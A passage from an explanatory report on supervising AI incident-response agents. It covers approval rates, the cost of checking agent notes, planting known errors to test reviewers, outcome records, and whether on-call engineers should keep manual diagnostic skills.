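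A high approval rate can be hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that people may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, not because they trust the agent more. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often. Those users may have been watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent whose mistakes are visible, but it would work less well for all-clears, where mistakes are harder to see.

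Requiring a check on every note can also use up the time the agent saves. Google compared incidents with and without an AI-generated hypothesis and found that the hypothesis reduced the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%, or six minutes for an incident that would otherwise take an hour. A ten-minute check before every fix would make such incidents longer than they were without the AI, unless the check saved at least four minutes on average by preventing wrong fixes.

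This is a good argument against checking every note, but it is weaker for an inaccurate agent such as Meta's and doesn't apply to risky actions. A team could instead require a check only when the checking rule justifies one. Before a change that is hard to reverse, reviewers would usually test the cause against at least one rival explanation and get a second approval.

### Planted errors and outcome records

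A team can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting wrong notes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this for agents whose actions need human approval. Reviewers receive a proposal that is clearly wrong in substance, and the system blocks the action if they approve it. The paper also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal.

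Review times and rejection rates are easier to collect than results from planted errors, but less informative. A reviewer who accepts a long note in five seconds probably hasn't checked it, but one who takes five minutes may have been doing something else. Few rejections could mean that the reviewer is careless or that the agent is accurate. With a planted error, the team knows what the right decision was.

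Planting wrong notes in live incidents and alerts is too dangerous. It would be safer to replay old incidents and alerts during quiet hours and tell the reviewer the answer straight afterwards. The planted notes should contain mistakes the agent has really made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. These replays would also give reviewers practice with the agent's errors and feedback on their own decisions.

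The results take time to become reliable. If a team that gets 250 notes a month adds five planted ones each month, it will have 20 results after four months. If reviewers catch 15 of the 20, their true success rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. Twenty results are enough to identify a team that approves everything, but not to compare individual engineers.

For each real note, the team needs to record the cause the agent named, how confident it was, what the engineer did in response, the cause established later, and any time lost. The team could use these outcome records to calculate the agent's accuracy for each type of incident, which the checking rule depends on.

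When a Google engineer declares an incident under control, the system saves engineers time by suggesting which fixes were applied. The engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestions, and Google uses the answers as reference data for testing its agents. A hurried engineer may accept a wrong suggestion, which then becomes part of the official record. Google has experts review a varied sample of incidents by hand, which should catch some of these errors.

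### Whether engineers should keep practising by hand

Google and some reliability engineers disagree about how much manual skill to preserve. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive" once AI takes over low-level repairs. They think engineers should instead design the limits agents work within, prepare the data used to test the agents, and supervise their behaviour.

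Palcuie and Kalache worry about what happens when the agent fails. According to a summary of a report in The Register, Palcuie warned at QCon that engineers who rely too much on AI may lose their skills, and said companies should keep training them. Kalache adds that engineers safely learn how a system behaves from routine incidents. Uptime Labs argues similarly in InfoQ (2026) but, like Rootly, has a stake in simulations.

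Google's results support its view of routine work. Besides the 10% improvement from hypotheses, its AI-generated investigation dashboards cut the average time to bring supported incidents under control by about 44%. Making engineers do all that work by hand to stay in practice would prolong outages for customers. But an average is weak evidence about rare, difficult incidents, where Palcuie and Kalache expect the trouble.

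Google's system also depends on people who can diagnose such incidents. When its agent can't find the cause, or the situation is outside its safe limits, it hands the incident to an engineer along with a record of its investigation. The engineer has to judge whether the agent's reasoning went wrong and then find a cause that the agent couldn't. Bainbridge (1983) argued that an operator who takes over in these conditions needs more skill than usual. Google's experts also need diagnostic skill to check the reference data for its agents.

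Separating two meanings of "manual skill" resolves part of the disagreement. An engineer probably doesn't need to practise typing the commands that move traffic away from a failing data centre if software does it more safely. But the engineer may still need to work out why the data centre is failing whenever the agent can't find the cause or names the wrong one.

There is some evidence that automation weakens skills, such as the decline among the Polish endoscopists, but none of it comes from tracking on-call engineers over time. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids for a control task and found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated one. In the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, argues that over-reliance on AI can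 double recovery times. Reed bases this claim on stories from real incidents, which can show that it happens but not how often.

Google's position would be stronger if agents eventually solved the hardest incidents too, because engineers would then rarely have to take over. Until then, some practice seems worth the small amount of time it takes. If ten engineers each spend two hours a quarter on a drill, the team uses 80 hours a year. Meta's 28-hour network failure involved more than 50 engineers, so ending one such incident two hours sooner could save over 100 working hours, as well as two hours of disruption for users. Nobody has shown that drills shorten incidents, but a team could test whether they help by giving half its engineers regular drills and comparing how well both halves diagnose new simulated faults without the agent.
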